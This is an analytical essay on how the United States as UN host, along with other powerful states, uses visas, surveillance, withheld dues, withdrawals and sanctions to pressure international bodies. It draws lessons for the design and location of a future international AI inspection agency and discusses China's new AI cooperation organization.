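The United States needed other governments' votes to dismiss Bustani in The Hague. As the host country in New York, it can keep an official out of a UN meeting on its own, because most people who come to the headquarters from abroad need an American visa. American companies also carry the calls and internet traffic of the UN and of member states' offices in the city, called missions. A treaty limits what the United States may do with these powers, but it and the UN have disagreed since at least 1953 about what the treaty allows.

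### The Headquarters Agreement

The agreement that the United Nations (1947) signed with the United States forbids American authorities to impose "any impediments" on people travelling to or from the headquarters. It covers members' representatives, UN officials, experts on UN missions, accredited journalists and anyone else whom the UN invites on official business. It applies regardless of relations between their governments and the United States. The United States must issue their visas free of charge and "as promptly as possible", but the agreement sets no deadline, so it is hard to prove a breach when a visa arrives too late.

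The UN headquarters is inviolable, so American police, soldiers and officials may enter on duty only with the Secretary-General's consent. The UN must not shelter fugitives from American law there.

Disputes over the agreement that negotiation does not settle go to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. The Secretary-General names one, the US secretary of state names another, and those two choose the third. If they cannot agree, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses the third. The agreement has no provision for a US refusal to name an arbitrator.

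### The security reservation

The United States claims an exception for its own security, based on the joint resolution in which Congress authorised the agreement. It brought the agreement into force subject to that resolution. Section 6 preserves the country's right to safeguard national security "and completely to control the entrance of aliens" into any territory other than the headquarters district, its immediate vicinity and the routes people need to reach it.

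American officials read this as two separate rights, so that the United States can exclude a security threat even from the headquarters. UN lawyers answer that the section does not apply to someone who is going only to the headquarters. They also point out that the agreement contains no such reservation, and they question whether an American law can add one. The UN's reading seems stronger, because a right to exclude anyone the host calls a threat would largely cancel the duty to admit delegates from hostile countries. The United States can reply that it stated its condition openly at the time.

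At first, neither side wanted a dispute over the wording. The US State Department's *Implementation of the Headquarters Agreement and Section 6 Reservation* (1953) recommended a practical arrangement with Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld rather than a legal argument with the whole organization. Hammarskjöld accepted that the United States could exclude a person if there was "clear and convincing evidence" that the person meant to use the trip as cover for activities against American security. American officials promised to consult him about serious cases.

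The dispute arose again in 2014, when the United States refused a visa to Hamid Aboutalebi, Iran's choice as UN ambassador, over his link to the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. John Bellinger, a former State Department legal adviser, relied on the American statute to defend the refusal, while Opinio Juris' *There Is No General “Security Exception” in the UNHQ Agreement Act* (2014) argued that even the statute did not allow it. Iran eventually sent someone else. Sharon's *Can the US legally ban Mahmoud Abbas and the PA* notes that there is still no definitive ruling, so the United States applies its own interpretation.

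### The Palestinian mission and Arafat's visa in 1988

The UN came closest to a ruling in 1988. In December 1987, Congress had banned the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) from keeping offices in the United States. The PLO had been a UN observer since 1974 and had a mission in Manhattan. The Secretary-General asked for arbitration, but the United States would not take part, and the attorney general insisted that he had to close the mission whatever the Headquarters Agreement required.

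On March 2 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. In April the judges unanimously answered that it did, in the advisory opinion *Applicability of the obligation to arbitrate under section 21*. They did not decide whether closing the mission would break the agreement, and they could not make the United States name an arbitrator.

The US attorney general sued to close the mission, but the government promised to leave it open until the case ended, according to Quimbee's *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under § 21*, a summary for law students. In June, Judge Edmund Palmieri ruled that a later law overrides a treaty only if Congress has clearly shown that it wants this, and that Congress had not done so here. The government did not appeal. The mission survived because the host's courts were independent, which an agency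 could not count on in every country.

The same year, Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, sought a visa to attend the General Assembly. The UN forwarded his request to the United States on November 9. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, refused it later that month, accusing Arafat of supporting terrorism.

In the United Nations' *Statement by the Legal Counsel* (1988), the UN's chief lawyer replied that Washington had not consulted the Secretary-General, though it had promised to in 1953. He added that it had not alleged that Arafat would do anything in New York to endanger American security, so the refusal failed Hammarskjöld's test. The United States argued that it had occasionally refused visas since 1954 and that the UN had acquiesced. The lawyer denied that the UN had acquiesced, explaining that it had let a case drop only when the government concerned did not pursue it.

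The Assembly voted 151 to 2 to deplore Washington's refusal to let Arafat into New York, and it moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where he spoke on December 13. The dispute brought his speech more attention than it would otherwise have had. The move worked because the Assembly needed little more than a hall and interpreters for a few days. A body with laboratories or secure computers could not move so easily.

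### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, refused or revoked visas for a Palestinian delegation of about 80 people, including President Mahmoud Abbas. France, Britain, Canada and other countries were about to recognize a Palestinian state. According to IPS, a news agency, campaigners cited the General Assembly's 1988 move to Geneva as a precedent. The Assembly instead voted 145 to 5, with 6 abstentions, to let Abbas submit a recorded video speech, and added that this would not set a precedent for future debates (United Nations, 2025).

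A year later the United States refused the delegation visas again. It complained that the Palestinian Authority was still pursuing Israel in international courts and paying the families of prisoners convicted of attacks on Israelis (Lee, 2026, *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation*). Both complaints are about Palestinian policy, and neither is evidence that Abbas would endanger American security by speaking in New York.

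This time the Assembly went further and voted 152 to 3, with 4 abstentions, to let Palestinian leaders send recorded statements to any high-level UN meeting they cannot attend because of such a ban, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU autorise Mahmoud Abbas à participer au débat général* (2026). Video solved the immediate problem, but it probably also made refusals easier for Washington, because the Assembly no longer has to choose between excluding a speaker and moving the meeting out of New York. Abbas still missed the private meetings where much of the week's diplomacy takes place.

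In May 2026 the United States also refused a visa to Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister who was due to speak at a Security Council debate organized by China. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, missed the same debate because of what his ministry called "visa issues". PassBlue's *US Blocks Iranian and Russian VIPs From Participating in Security Council Debate* (2026) reports that a UN spokesman, asked whether refusals were increasing, told reporters that he seemed to get the question "slightly more frequently" than he used to.

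In September Sudan's military leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, did not get a visa for the Assembly. The UN secretariat raised his case with the American authorities without success, according to *Sudan’s Al Burhan not granted US visa to attend UN* (Massoud, 2026). In a speech carried by Arab News (*Sudan criticizes US over failure to grant UN entry to leader*, 2026), Sudan's foreign minister, who did get in, asked the UN to formally examine the refusal. Iranian state media said that the United States had also refused visas to part of President Masoud Pezeshkian's delegation, including his communications team. But Pezeshkian himself was due to travel only months after American strikes on his country (AFP, *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members*, 2026), so the headquarters agreement still had some force even during a war.

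Denying visas to less prominent people can do more harm to technical work. In 2019 the UN Disarmament Commission could not hold its formal session because Russia blocked the start in protest after the head of its delegation had not received a visa. The United States also limits the movements of some diplomats. Since 2019 it has confined Iranian diplomats to a small part of New York, and in 2025 it barred them from shopping at wholesale stores such as Costco without permission.

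### A visa threat over a UN post

A 2026 case comes closer to control over the organization itself. In May the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats in Jerusalem to press the Palestinians to withdraw their UN ambassador, Riyad Mansour, as a candidate for one of the General Assembly's 21 vice-presidencies. The department noted that Washington had spared the Palestinian mission's staff from visa sanctions in 2025, and added that it "would be unfortunate to have to revisit any available options". NPR's *The U.S. threatens to revoke the Palestinian U.N. ambassador's visa* (2026) quotes the cable, which The Guardian had published first.

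Mansour withdrew that week, and Lebanon's ambassador took his place. The Assembly president's spokesperson confirmed the withdrawal, according to NPR's *Palestinians drop bid for a senior U.N. role after U.S. pressure* (2026). The State Department would not discuss individual visas but said it took its obligations to the UN seriously.

The Headquarters Agreement forbids the United States to make a delegate leave because of official activities. In the cable, Washington objected that Mansour had accused Israel of genocide and might preside over important sessions. Both are part of a UN diplomat's work. Washington would have found it hard to carry out the threat without breaking the agreement, but the threat alone was enough. The post carries little power, and no UN decision changed as a result, but the same method could keep a rival's candidate off the governing board of an agency with much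 more to decide.

### The host country committee

Governments take their complaints to the Committee on Relations with the Host Country, which the Assembly created in 1971. It reports to the Assembly and can make recommendations to the Secretary-General. According to its chair, the Cyprus Mission to the UN (2025), the committee met six times in the year to November 2025, and its recurring subjects included visas and travel limits. Iran complains frequently. In 2020 it told the committee that it had applied for its foreign minister's visa on December 20, 2019, for a Security Council meeting on January 9, and that the United States had refused it.

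The committee cannot order the United States to issue a visa. It normally adopts recommendations by consensus, and the United States is a member, so Washington can weaken any text it dislikes. In 2019 the Assembly warned that it would seriously consider arbitration if the problems continued, but no arbitration has followed.

The United States argues that refusals are rare. According to the United Nations, the US representative told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2023 that 99% of visas for that year's high-level week had been issued. The figure shows that the United States is not trying to exclude delegates generally. It is weaker evidence of restraint in the cases that matter most to Washington, because excluding a particular opponent requires refusing only one visa.

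The legal committee returned to the subject on November 6, 2026. Malaysia argued that a host's duties should not depend on its relations with other governments. The United States said it could decide on travel limits and other benefits that fall outside the agreement, according to News Made Clear's *UN delegations raise concerns over US visa decisions* (2026). Its representative did not answer the Palestinian and Sudanese complaints individually.

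### Eavesdropping

People usually learn of a visa refusal because the rejected official complains. Eavesdropping mostly becomes public through leaks, and governments seldom confirm it. The UN considers eavesdropping illegal. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes UN premises inviolable wherever they are, and diplomatic law gives member states' missions similar protection.

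The best-known case concerns the failed attempt to win Security Council approval for the invasion of Iraq. In a memo on January 31, 2003, an NSA official asked GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, for help monitoring Council members. The official named Angola, Bulgaria, Cameroon, Chile and Guinea, and asked for extra attention to Pakistan. The NSA wanted the members' voting plans, negotiating positions and anything else that could give American policymakers "an edge". Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked the memo, and The Observer published it on March 2.

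Gun admitted leaking the memo. The British government charged her under the Official Secrets Act, then dropped the case when it came to court in February 2004. Washington never confirmed that the memo was real, but Britain is unlikely to have prosecuted her for leaking a forgery. The memo proves that the NSA asked for the surveillance, but it does not show what the NSA obtained. Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, Mexico's ambassador at the time, later said that an American diplomat had rejected a compromise by the undecided members only hours after they discussed it in private. Even if the United States learned of the compromise by eavesdropping, as he suspected, the information did not win it the votes it needed.

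The day after Gun's case collapsed, Clare Short, who had been a British cabinet minister in 2003, said she had read transcripts of Kofi Annan's conversations. Tony Blair, the prime minister, called her irresponsible but would neither confirm nor deny her claim. Her account is first-hand, but it concerns British spying and does not show where the conversations were intercepted.

In 2009 the US government sent its diplomats a list of information to collect about the UN, including officials' credit-card and frequent-flyer numbers, biometric data, and passwords and encryption keys for their communications. WikiLeaks published the directive in 2010. The State Department acknowledged that such requests existed and attributed them to the intelligence agencies, but denied that its diplomats were spies. There is little public evidence of how much the diplomats collected.

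In August 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken the encryption of the UN's videoconferencing system the year before, and that within three weeks the number of decrypted communications had risen from 12 to 458. That October a UN spokesman said the United States had given assurances that it was not monitoring the UN's communications and would not do so in future, but he did not say whether the assurances covered the past.

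Most of this spying did not depend on being the host, since the NSA can intercept communications in many countries. But in 2015 The New York Times and ProPublica reported, also from Snowden's documents, that AT&T, the American telephone company that provided the UN's internet service, had helped the NSA carry out a secret court order to wiretap all internet traffic at the UN headquarters. Neither AT&T nor the NSA confirmed the account, but only a host can easily order the local provider to connect such a tap, which spares its own agents from entering inviolable premises.

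### Vienna, Geneva and The Hague

A smaller host usually has less reason to exclude anyone. In February 2023 Austria, citing its duties as host, let Russian parliamentarians under European sanctions attend a Vienna meeting of the parliamentary assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Poland had refused to admit Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, for an OSCE ministerial meeting it hosted two months earlier. Both countries belong to the EU, but Poland strongly supported Ukraine in the war, while Austria is militarily neutral and values hosting international bodies.

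Even a willing host cannot always ensure that delegates can reach a meeting. Lavrov cancelled a trip to the UN in Geneva in 2022 because EU countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. An agency's staff are also still exposed to pressure from other countries when its seat is neutral, as when the United States sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague.

A neutral host country gives an agency even less protection against spying. The United States intercepted ElBaradei's calls although his agency was in Vienna. In 2004 the UN confirmed that a listening device had been found in a meeting room at its Geneva headquarters, and nobody has publicly established who planted it. Austria long attracted foreign intelligence services because its law punished espionage only when it harmed Austria.

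A neutral host government may know about foreign spying and keep it secret. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and could read much of the traffic. An agency that bought its machines to avoid American surveillance could have been helping to fund that surveillance. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about this since 1993.

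A capable host can protect an agency from other countries' spies. In April 2018 the Netherlands caught and expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who were trying to get into the OPCW's wireless network, using hacking equipment in a car beside its headquarters. The Dutch security services could do this because they watch what happens around the building. That surveillance might worry an agency that was in a dispute with the Netherlands.

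### What an AI agency's host could reach

Most of what happens at the UN eventually becomes public, so learning it early is useful only briefly. Some of an AI agency's information would stay valuable for much longer. A chip register would show who owned the most powerful chips and where they were. Rivals could learn from it how much computing power a country had, which companies were evading export controls, and which buildings to attack in a war. Inspection data could reveal how a company trained its models.

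Model weights would be the most valuable thing for the host to steal. Unlike enriched uranium, they can be copied without anything going missing, and the weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives. The host could try to steal them without entering the agency's premises, by recruiting a local technician, tampering with equipment on its way to the building, or compelling a company that supplied the network to help.

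Cloud storage could extend that reach well beyond the host country. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American companies to produce data they control, even if they store it abroad. A headquarters in Geneva would therefore only partly protect the agency's data if it used an American cloud provider. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, so a headquarters in Shanghai or a Chinese provider would raise the same concern. Encryption would help if the agency alone held the keys, though it would have to decrypt the data whenever its staff worked on it.

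Visas would matter more to an AI agency than they do for speeches at the UN. Abbas could address the General Assembly by video, but an engineer could not safely examine secret chip designs that way. By delaying the visa of a specialist from a rival state for six weeks and calling the delay administrative, the host could leave the analysis to its own nationals. A new host-country agreement could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for visas and by letting an outside authority appoint an arbitrator if the host refused to.

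The simplest protection is to keep the most sensitive material out of the headquarters. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises instead of taking it to Vienna. AI inspectors could similarly test a model inside the company's data centre and bring back only the results, which would leave the agency's host country much less to steal. But the inspectors would have to work on equipment that the inspected country controlled, and they would have no copy of the model to check if they later suspected that the country had shown them the wrong one.

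## Withheld dues, withdrawals and sanctions: American pressure since 2025

The United States can keep people out of UN meetings only because the UN's headquarters is in New York. Since January 2025 it has also put pressure on international bodies based in other countries by leaving them, withholding money, and sanctioning officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, a court it never joined.

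Views differ on what a powerful state gains by leaving. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) says some members of Congress worry that exit would end the state's influence and leave room for rivals. Another view is closer to Stone's account of the IMF, in which the other members give way because the strongest state can manage without them. Schaefer, a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, told Congress in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (2026) that withholding and pressure have historically been "the most effective method" of getting the UN to reform.

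### The withdrawals

On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. In July 2025 the administration announced that the United States would also leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, at the end of 2026. On January 7, 2026, Trump told American officials to stop taking part in or funding 66 more bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. They included UN Women, the UN climate convention and the IPCC, whose chair Washington had helped to replace in 2002. In September the United States left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group. Only Russia and Belarus had left it before, according to *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (Lee, 2026).

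Schaefer thinks the withdrawals are defensible but complains that the White House seldom explained them. An organization cannot change its policy to keep a member that has not said what it wants, so most of the 66 exits are poor tests of whether threats work. He also objects that the review of memberships left many useful organizations unsure of their funding. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, describes funding limits even for two inspectorates that the State Department itself considers good for American security.

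The WHO did not give way, although losing the United States, its largest donor, led it to cut its 2026–27 budget by about a fifth. In May 2025 its remaining members raised their own dues and adopted a pandemic preparedness agreement that the United States had stopped negotiating. China promised the WHO $500 million over five years, much less than the United States used to give, and has shown little sign of replacing American money across the UN. By Schaefer's figures, China gave the whole UN system $265 million in voluntary contributions in 2024, while the United States gave $11 billion.

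The United States had also put pressure on UNESCO before 2025. It stopped paying dues in 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine, and left at the end of 2018. Its departure did not reverse Palestine's admission, and it left the United States without a say when UNESCO's members adopted a global recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The Biden administration rejoined in 2023, arguing that the American absence had helped China in a body that sets standards for teaching science and technology.

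### The UN's unpaid dues

The UN is a better test of the second view because the United States has remained a member and has told the UN what it wants. The American share is 22% of the regular budget and about 26% of the peacekeeping budget. In 2025 the United States paid nothing into the regular budget, according to ARY News' *UN seeks clarity on when US will pay dues, and how much*. The table shows how much the United States owes, according to the UN. Washington disputes the total, partly because a 1994 American law caps its share of peacekeeping at 25%.

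| Date in 2026 | Regular budget | Peacekeeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of February | $2.19 billion | $2.40 billion | $4.59 billion |
| April 30 | $2.04 billion | $2.25 billion | $4.28 billion |
| September 30 | $1.31 billion | $2.95 billion | $4.26 billion |

In September the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget, but its peacekeeping debt had grown by nearly as much over the summer.

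The UN cut its regular budget for 2026 by $270 million, or about 7%, from the year before and abolished some 2,900 posts. In June the General Assembly also approved a peacekeeping budget 10% below the previous one, according to the United Nations. Schaefer credits American withholding for the cuts and is probably right about their scale, but an organization without cash has to cut spending whether or not it accepts the debtor's demands. Many other governments also wanted savings, and Secretary-General Guterres had started his own reform programme in March 2025.

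American demands have gone beyond cutting costs. *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues* (Brunnstrom, 2026) describes two diplomatic notes listing nine reforms that the United States wanted in return for releasing more money. Most concerned pensions, business-class travel, senior posts and peacekeeping. One would stop China from paying tens of millions of dollars a year into a fund in the Secretary-General's office. The fund is a legitimate concern, since earmarked money could give China influence over the office. But the United States was withholding dues it already owed to reduce a rival's influence, while earmarking most of its own contributions. China replied that American arrears were the root cause of the crisis, and a UN spokesman said that paying dues was "a treaty obligation".

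The Security Council provides the best evidence that the threat to leave works. In 2025 it agreed to end the UN force in Lebanon, backed a new force against gangs in Haiti and endorsed Trump's Board of Peace for Gaza. After the vote on Haiti, the United States paid $684 million of its peacekeeping dues. Schaefer quotes the UN analyst Richard Gowan, who reports that Council members fear Trump may abandon the UN if they do not go along. But they also fear the American veto and penalties, so it is hard to say how much the threat to leave added.

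The UN has refused or been slow to meet other demands. Congress required the State Department to seek written agreements giving American auditors access to the accounts of every international body it funds. No UN body had signed one by June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The United States and United Nations Reform*, 2026). In September a State Department spokesman told IANS that Washington was pressing for cuts of more than $1 billion (*US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts*, 2026). Guterres's proposed budget for 2027 is only $40.8 million lower than the one for 2026 (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026), though the two figures may not cover the same spending.

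The UN's humanitarian office has let the United States choose which countries its money helps, but has resisted new American rules for everyone who receives the aid. At the end of 2025 the United States pledged $2 billion for relief in selected countries, excluding Afghanistan and Yemen. The money was to go through the office under a confidential memorandum that strengthened its position relative to other relief agencies, according to *Inside US-UN plan to remake funding for humanitarian crises* (Lynch, 2026). The following April, the office's head, Tom Fletcher, said he would refuse future money that came with new American restrictions on abortion and other matters. "I cannot take that money under those conditions," he said, as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *UN Official Would Reject US Funds with Discriminatory Conditions* (2026).

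The other members have also made late payment less damaging. The UN used to credit unspent money back to governments even when the money had never arrived, much as the OPCW's rules did in 2002. In June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns only money it has (UN News, 2026). The change also affects China, which owed $429 million at the end of April. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026), blames China for paying very late.

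The UN has some leverage of its own, since a member that owes two years' dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. A UN spokesman said the September payment had removed that risk for the United States in 2027, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The State Department had said it would release the money only if reforms continued, so Washington could present the payment as a reward even though it also needed to pay to keep its vote. However, the rule has limited force against permanent members of the Security Council, because it does not affect votes there.

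### Forecasts and shipping

A threat to leave may also have changed an agency's technical work. In July 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States would quit the International Energy Agency (IEA) unless it reformed. He thought its forecasts underestimated demand for oil. That November the IEA brought back a scenario it had dropped several years earlier. The scenario assumes that governments adopt no new policies, and oil demand in it keeps rising until 2050. The IEA kept its other scenarios, and the old one is useful because governments often miss their targets. Even so, the threat probably helped to bring it back. An AI agency that published forecasts of dangerous capabilities would be open to the same pressure, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a concession from an honest change of method.

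The International Maritime Organization in London offers a rare comparison between leaving negotiations and taking part in them. In April 2025 American delegates walked out of talks there on a plan to charge ships for greenhouse-gas emissions, and the other governments approved it by 63 votes to 16. The plan needed a second vote in October. This time the United States took part and threatened countries that supported the plan with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. Governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters also opposed the plan, so the threats were not the only cause. But the walkout had not stopped the plan, and the threats worked only after the United States had returned to the talks.

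### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It claims jurisdiction over crimes committed in its member states, even by citizens of countries that have not joined. The United States and Israel are not members and reject that claim. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza.

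On February 6, 2025, Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on anyone who helps the International Criminal Court investigate Americans or citizens of allied countries that have not accepted its jurisdiction. The first target was the prosecutor, Karim Khan. By the end of the year the United States had sanctioned eleven officials: Khan, his two deputies and eight judges. It sanctioned two of the judges three days after they ruled against Israel in an appeal, and gave the ruling as the reason.

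The order freezes the officials' property in the United States and bars them and their close relatives from entering the country. Few of the officials have much property there. The sanctions hurt mainly because they prohibit Americans and American companies from providing the officials with money, goods or services. Foreign banks often comply too, since they need American banks to process dollar payments and fear penalties.

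Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled a hotel booking he had made in France. Visa and Mastercard payments stopped working for him. The Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to bank accounts in Britain and that some organizations that help the court gather evidence had stopped working with it. Lawyers warned the court's American employees that they could face arrest if they went home. In September 2025, when Washington was considering sanctions on the whole court, Reuters reported that the court had paid its staff's salaries for the rest of the year in advance.

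In July 2025 a federal court in Maine blocked the government from enforcing the order against two human-rights advocates who had sued, because the order probably violated their freedom of speech. The ruling did not protect anyone else.

Despite the sanctions, the judges refused in July 2025 to withdraw the warrants and continued to rule against Israel. In December Reuters reported that Washington was also demanding a change to the court's founding treaty to rule out any prosecution of Trump and his senior officials. Only the member states could make that change.

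An earlier case is more ambiguous. In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, over an investigation that covered American forces in Afghanistan. President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. That September Khan, citing limited resources, said he would focus on the Taliban and Islamic State and give the alleged American crimes lower priority. His explanation is plausible, and he was no longer under any threat. But he had seen what happened to Bensouda and would have known, without being told, which choice Washington preferred.

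### The prosecutor's email

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied in June that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft denied cutting off its services to the court as a whole, which leaves open whether the company or the court's own staff disconnected Khan. If the staff did it, they may have wanted to protect everyone else's service. In either case, the prosecutor lost his work email because of an order by a government with no seat on any of the court's governing bodies.

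In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German government. The court would then depend less on Microsoft but would still depend on other suppliers, such as payment card companies. Governments other than Washington can also put pressure on a customer through its supplier. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions, and restored the service after Nayara sued.

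The European Union has a law that can forbid European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions. Members of the European Parliament and some governments asked the European Commission to apply it to the ICC order, but the Commission had not done so by the end of 2025. Even if it had, the banks might not have complied, since a bank could well prefer a European fine to losing access to dollars.

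### An AI agency with American suppliers

An AI agency would find it harder than a court to replace American suppliers. It would need powerful chips to test models, and might also use leading AI models to search a company's code and training records for signs of a violation. The best chips and models come mainly from American companies, which also run most of the large cloud services.

A government could cut off some of these much faster than others. Chips in the agency's own building would keep working, although replacements might need an American export licence. Access to a cloud service or to a model over the internet could end the same day. Anthropic's customers lost access this way in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. An agency halfway through an inspection could lose its tools and much of its working data.

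Washington could also sanction a single inspector who had found against an American company. The agency's contracts would continue, but the inspector might lose access to a bank account and online services, and colleagues working on later American cases would know why. Sanctioning one inspector would be closer to capture than cutting off the whole agency, because the agency would keep publishing findings that other countries relied on.

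The agency could protect itself by owning enough computers for its essential work and keeping its own copies of models with published weights, which nobody can switch off remotely. It would give up some capability, since the strongest models' weights are not published. Many of the best published models are Chinese, and relying on Chinese companies for updates and support would give Beijing similar leverage. The founding treaty could also require members to exempt the agency, its staff and its suppliers from national sanctions. The exemption would also need to be in American law, so that a bank or cloud company in the United States could rely on it in court.

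An American threat to leave would probably be stronger in an AI agency than it is at the UN. If the United States left, the UN would lose a large part of its money, but an AI inspectorate would also lose access to most of the world's compute, and other members might concede a great deal to prevent that. But by leaving, the United States would probably give up international inspections in China. If it badly wanted those inspections, the other members would have less reason to believe the threat.

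## China's objections to US-led institutions and the AI organization it founded in Shanghai

Long before 2025, the Chinese government accused the United States of abusing its position in international institutions, and it cites this alleged abuse as a reason to build its own. The newest is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes it as the world's first intergovernmental body for dealing with AI. Although WAICO has no power to inspect anyone, it provides the first chance to apply the test for capture to an AI organization, with China as the member suspected of capturing it.

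### The complaint about American power

China's foreign ministry made its broadest case in a February 2023 paper, *US Hegemony and Its Perils*. The ministry accused Washington of controlling the world economy partly through weighted voting, and cited the IMF's 85% majority rule. China is under-represented at the IMF, but the 85% rule does not apply to ordinary loans.

In September 2025 President Xi Jinping launched a Global Governance Initiative. In its concept paper, China objects that developing countries have too little representation, that unilateral sanctions violate international law, and that the world lacks adequate rules for new fields such as AI. Chinese diplomats accept sanctions only if the Security Council has ordered them. This principle is less impartial because China can veto any sanctions against itself.

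In June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a white paper titled *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. At the launch, the government announced it was stepping up preparations for the AI organization, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the plan as a response to developing countries' call to close the digital divide.

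In its basic text on AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China calls for every country to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It also opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China backed the UN as the main channel for digital governance and supported the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI. Xi told the Shanghai conference on July 17, 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026).

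The United States has given these complaints some support. It has limited chip exports without any international mandate and organized its partners into groups that it leads. One group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with seven members and now has 25. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. ChinaTechNews reports that the State Department then drafted a letter warning the 35 against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft was very likely aimed at WAICO, though it named neither WAICO nor China, and the department had not sent it by mid-August.

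China's own conduct weakens its case. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths, then suspended the rule for a year in a truce with Washington. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leaders of Chinese AI companies felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights, but it also mentions public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting China's most advanced models.

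China also has practical reasons to prefer the UN. It has a veto in the Security Council, and developing countries, many of which borrow from China, form a large majority in the General Assembly. CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, interviewed three experts for *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). One of them, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, says China prefers UN processes controlled by governments to those that also give companies and civil society a voice.

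### Chinese views of an IAEA for AI

In the 2023 initiative, China declared its support for discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, which is further than the current American government would go. China has not proposed that such an institution inspect data centres. The 2023 initiative and the 2025 plan recommend grading AI systems by risk and testing them, but neither provides for inspectors with a right of entry.

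Several of China's leading scientists have called for much stronger international oversight. In November 2023, during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, the Financial Times reported on a statement whose signatories included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The signatories wanted an international regulator, mandatory registration and audits of advanced AI systems, and procedures for shutting systems down immediately. Two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, also served on the UN advisory body that considered an international AI agency in 2024. The body did not recommend one, but it concluded that states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

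Other Chinese authors start from unequal access. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes an analysis by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which contrasts a Chinese approach based on development and open sharing with an American one based on export controls and closed groups. The institute says the two countries could still cooperate on extreme risks, including lethal autonomous weapons and models that could help people make biological weapons. But it treats American restrictions as the main problem for an institution to solve, whereas the regulator that Yao and others want would also have to restrict Chinese companies.

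China's disputes with the IAEA bear on how it might treat a similar agency for AI. Since 2021 it has objected to AUKUS, an agreement under which the United States and Britain will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine, though no state has yet done so. China argued that this clause did not cover a transfer of weapons-grade uranium from nuclear powers, and that all the agency's members should decide the matter. In September 2022 Grossi reported that he was satisfied with the three governments' cooperation. China called his report one-sided and proposed a critical resolution, but withdrew it when it could not find enough support.

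The clause gives the agency a legal basis for dealing with Australia, so the case is weak evidence of capture so far. The evidence would be stronger if the agency were stricter with a country that had no American protection. Brazil, which is building a nuclear submarine, began talks with the agency about a similar arrangement in 2022. The terms the two countries get will be worth comparing.

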